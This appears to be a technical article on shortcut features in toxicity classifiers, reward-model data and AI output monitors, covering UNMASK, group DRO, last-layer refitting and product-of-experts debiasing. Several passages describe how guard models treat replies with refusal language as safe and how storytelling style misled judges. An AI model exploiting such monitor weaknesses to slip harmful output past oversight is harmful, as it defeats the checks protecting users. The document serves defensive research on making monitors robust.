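A person still has to review the list, because the edits can show that a classifier uses a feature but not whether it should. On CivilComments, a dataset of human comments labelled for toxicity, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so BERT isn't clearly wrong to rely on it.

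### Making the worst group count

UNMASK's code can also sort the training data into groups for retraining. For each pattern, it splits the examples by label and by whether the pattern is present. For bullets, this gives two groups of 450 examples where the presence or absence of bullets matches the label, and two groups of 50 where it doesn't.

A monitor that flags every bulleted reply is right on every reply in the first two groups and wrong on every reply in the others. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. A monitor that is right 85% of the time in every group has a worst-group accuracy of 85%. Ordinary training minimises average loss, so it tends to favour the first monitor.

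Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss on the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P_g [ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, P_g is the distribution of examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one example. In practice, training keeps shifting weight toward the groups with the highest loss. The developer needs group labels to train the classifier but not to use it.

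Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this has little effect if a large network can fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is little left to reduce in the worst one, even though the network still does badly on new examples from the small groups. Stopping training early solved much of this problem. The table gives test accuracy for BERT on MNLI, with groups based on negation words.

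| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Wrong labels can also harm training with group DRO. If one group has far more of them than the others, its loss stays high and, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns, the classifier may memorise the errors. Safety data could easily have such a group, since replies that begin with a refusal and then give harmful details are hard to label correctly.

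### Refitting only the last layer

The methods Ravuru and Srivastava tested include Deep Feature Reweighting but not group DRO. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting as a less compute-intensive alternative. A developer trains the network as usual, discards its last layer, and fits a new linear layer on data in which all groups are the same size. For the bulleted replies, the developer would take 50 examples from each of the four groups. Bullets would then carry no information about the label, as in domain randomisation.

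The method assumes that the earlier layers have learned the right feature even if the last layer relies on the wrong one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on images in which every water bird was over water and every land bird over land. When they mixed the backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but with a plain grey background it was about 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

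Results were similar on CivilComments, where the nuisance feature is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. After training only on toxic comments that mentioned such a group and harmless ones that did not, BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised this to 66.5%. If a classifier was trained on data in which harm and style always coincide, a developer may therefore be able to repair it without retraining the whole network, but would still need some examples of the missing combinations for the balanced set.

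The examples used for refitting should be new to the network. With the standard CivilComments training data, refitting the layer on examples the network had already seen gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.0%, compared with 70.1% when refitting on held-out examples. The network's activations on familiar examples from small groups differ from those on new ones, so a layer fitted to familiar examples works less well on new data.

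### Results on toxic comments

Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments usually covers 16 overlapping groups, each pairing one of eight identities with one of two labels. Kirichenko and colleagues used human annotations of the identities. UNMASK automatically found words for six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female". It also found three patterns unrelated to identity: insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". None of the ten patterns on this dataset concerned length or layout.

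The table compares results for BERT. The group DRO result is the one that Kirichenko and colleagues give for comparison.

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (UNMASK study) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Last layer refitted, UNMASK groups | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko) | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Last layer refitted, hand-labelled groups | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO, hand-labelled groups | 69.9% | 88.9% |

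UNMASK therefore matched the published result for hand-labelled groups and lost only 1.6 points in average accuracy. RoBERTa did about as well, with a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%. But Ravuru and Srivastava did not repeat the hand-labelled method in their own set-up. Their BERT model also started out better and gained less, 12.9 points compared with 14.5 in the earlier study. They took their balanced groups from the training data, which had worked poorly for Kirichenko and colleagues. A comparison with the same starting model and data would give a clearer answer.

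The search for patterns did seem to matter. With the same refitting method, groups based on the ten single words most strongly associated with a label, all of them insults, gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. Applying UNMASK's statistical filters to single words raised this to 68.2%, 3.7 points below the full pipeline.

### Results on sentence pairs

The paper's headline gain of 12.58 points came from a different retraining method and was measured on a different test set, HANS. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS from sentence pairs that mislead a classifier relying on simple cues, such as whether the two sentences share many words.

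The method was a version of product of experts. The developer first trains a small model that sees only which patterns are present, then trains the main classifier together with it. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) describes the simplest form, which multiplies their probabilities:

combined probability ∝ p(y) × b(y),

where p comes from the main classifier and b from the small model.

 When the developer deploys the classifier, the small model is left out.

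In the example of the bulleted replies, the small model gives a harmful list a 90% probability of harm from the bullets alone, so the main classifier has little left to learn from it. The small model gives a harmful paragraph only 10%, so the main classifier has to reach 90% to bring the combined probability to 50%. Training therefore concentrates on examples like this paragraph, where the formatting suggests the wrong label. The version that did best on HANS also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

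This version raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by no more than 1.2 points. But the simple cues give the right answer for half of the pairs in HANS. On the other half, BERT's accuracy rose from about 5% to only 37%.

No method was best on both tasks, as these worst-group accuracies show:

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Weighted product of experts |
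|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentence pairs | 62.1% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 71.3% | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| BERT, comments | 59.0% | 71.8% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa, comments | 55.7% | 72.1% | 61.8% |

Ravuru and Srivastava think refitting failed on sentence pairs because the shortcuts there involve sentence structure and affect all three labels, which is too much for a new last layer to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the same task from 65.9% to 74.7% by refitting on held-out data with hand-labelled negation groups. The choice of groups or the reuse of training data may have caused the failure.

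An average can also hide a change in the kind of error. With an ordinary product of experts on CivilComments, the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones when it used UNMASK's patterns instead of the simpler pattern lists. This was true of comments about each of the eight identities.

### Length, layout and apologies in AI replies

The AI replies came from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing reward models. These models score replies so that developers can train a language model to write better ones. In all but one subset, each prompt has one chosen reply and three rejected ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). UNMASK searched for patterns that separate the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

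| Subset | Pattern in the reply | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Focus | At least three bold sections | Rejected | 3.5 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Safety | At least eight line breaks | Rejected | 2.0 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |

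The relationship between layout and preference varies even within one benchmark. Bullets and bold text correlate with rejected replies in the Focus subset, while headers correlate with chosen replies in the Factuality subset. A classifier trained on one subset could learn a preference that is wrong for another.

The apology pattern is much stronger than the length pattern. In Focus, 82% of replies over 300 words were rejected, but so were three in four replies overall. In Safety, 89% of apologetic replies were chosen, compared with about 24% of other replies (calculated from the odds ratio). Part of the link between apologizing and being chosen is legitimate, because refusing is often the right answer to a harmful request.

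Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they didn't test any reward models, so their results describe only the data. Some patterns are probably accidents. In the Ties subset, for example, replies that name a Harry Potter house were more likely to be chosen, which probably reflects a single question. Splitting the data by prompt, so that all replies to one question stay on the same side of the split, would help remove such patterns.

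*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) tested nine guard models from six families for similar shortcuts and found that refusal language anywhere in a reply could make them treat the reply as safe. Guards trained on the Aegis2 dataset, or on data derived from it, were much less vulnerable, which suggests that the training data is a cause. The researchers reduced the effect by masking a small set of the network's components, without retraining the whole model.

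After identifying six likely shortcuts, *RewardExplainer* (2026) retrained three reward models not to rely on them. It had GPT-4o add each shortcut to rejected replies without improving their substance, and left the chosen replies unchanged. Fine-tuning on this data therefore trained the models not to score a reply higher for having the added feature. All three models improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their general performance.

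### Applying the method to an output monitor

BERT and RoBERTa are far smaller and older than current guard models, and the results don't show whether a newer model would have fewer shortcuts. RoBERTa relied on fewer patterns than BERT in sentence pairs, but its worst-group accuracy on toxic comments was 3.3 points lower before retraining. A developer would have to run the tests on their own monitor to find out. This is unlikely to be too expensive, since the language-model calls for one full run on sentence pairs cost about $10.

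Patterns also have to be simple enough to write as code. A program can count words, bullets or apologies, but it can't reliably recognise a story or a sarcastic tone. UNMASK would therefore probably miss the storytelling style that misled three of the four judges in the study by Eiras and colleagues. A language model could label such styles instead, though it would make some errors. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) takes a different approach. It trains a weak model on the ordinary data, lets it learn whatever shortcuts it finds, and uses it as the second model in a product of experts. This method needs no list of patterns, but it doesn't tell the developer what the shortcuts are.

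The editing stage may be harder to use on harmful replies than on film reviews or sentence pairs. GPT-4o might refuse to edit them, or it might remove some of the harm along with the bullets, which would make UNMASK wrongly report a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava found that an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, could replace GPT-4o in the search for patterns, but they did not test it as an editor. For layout, a developer could avoid both problems by stripping the bullets with a program that leaves every word in place.
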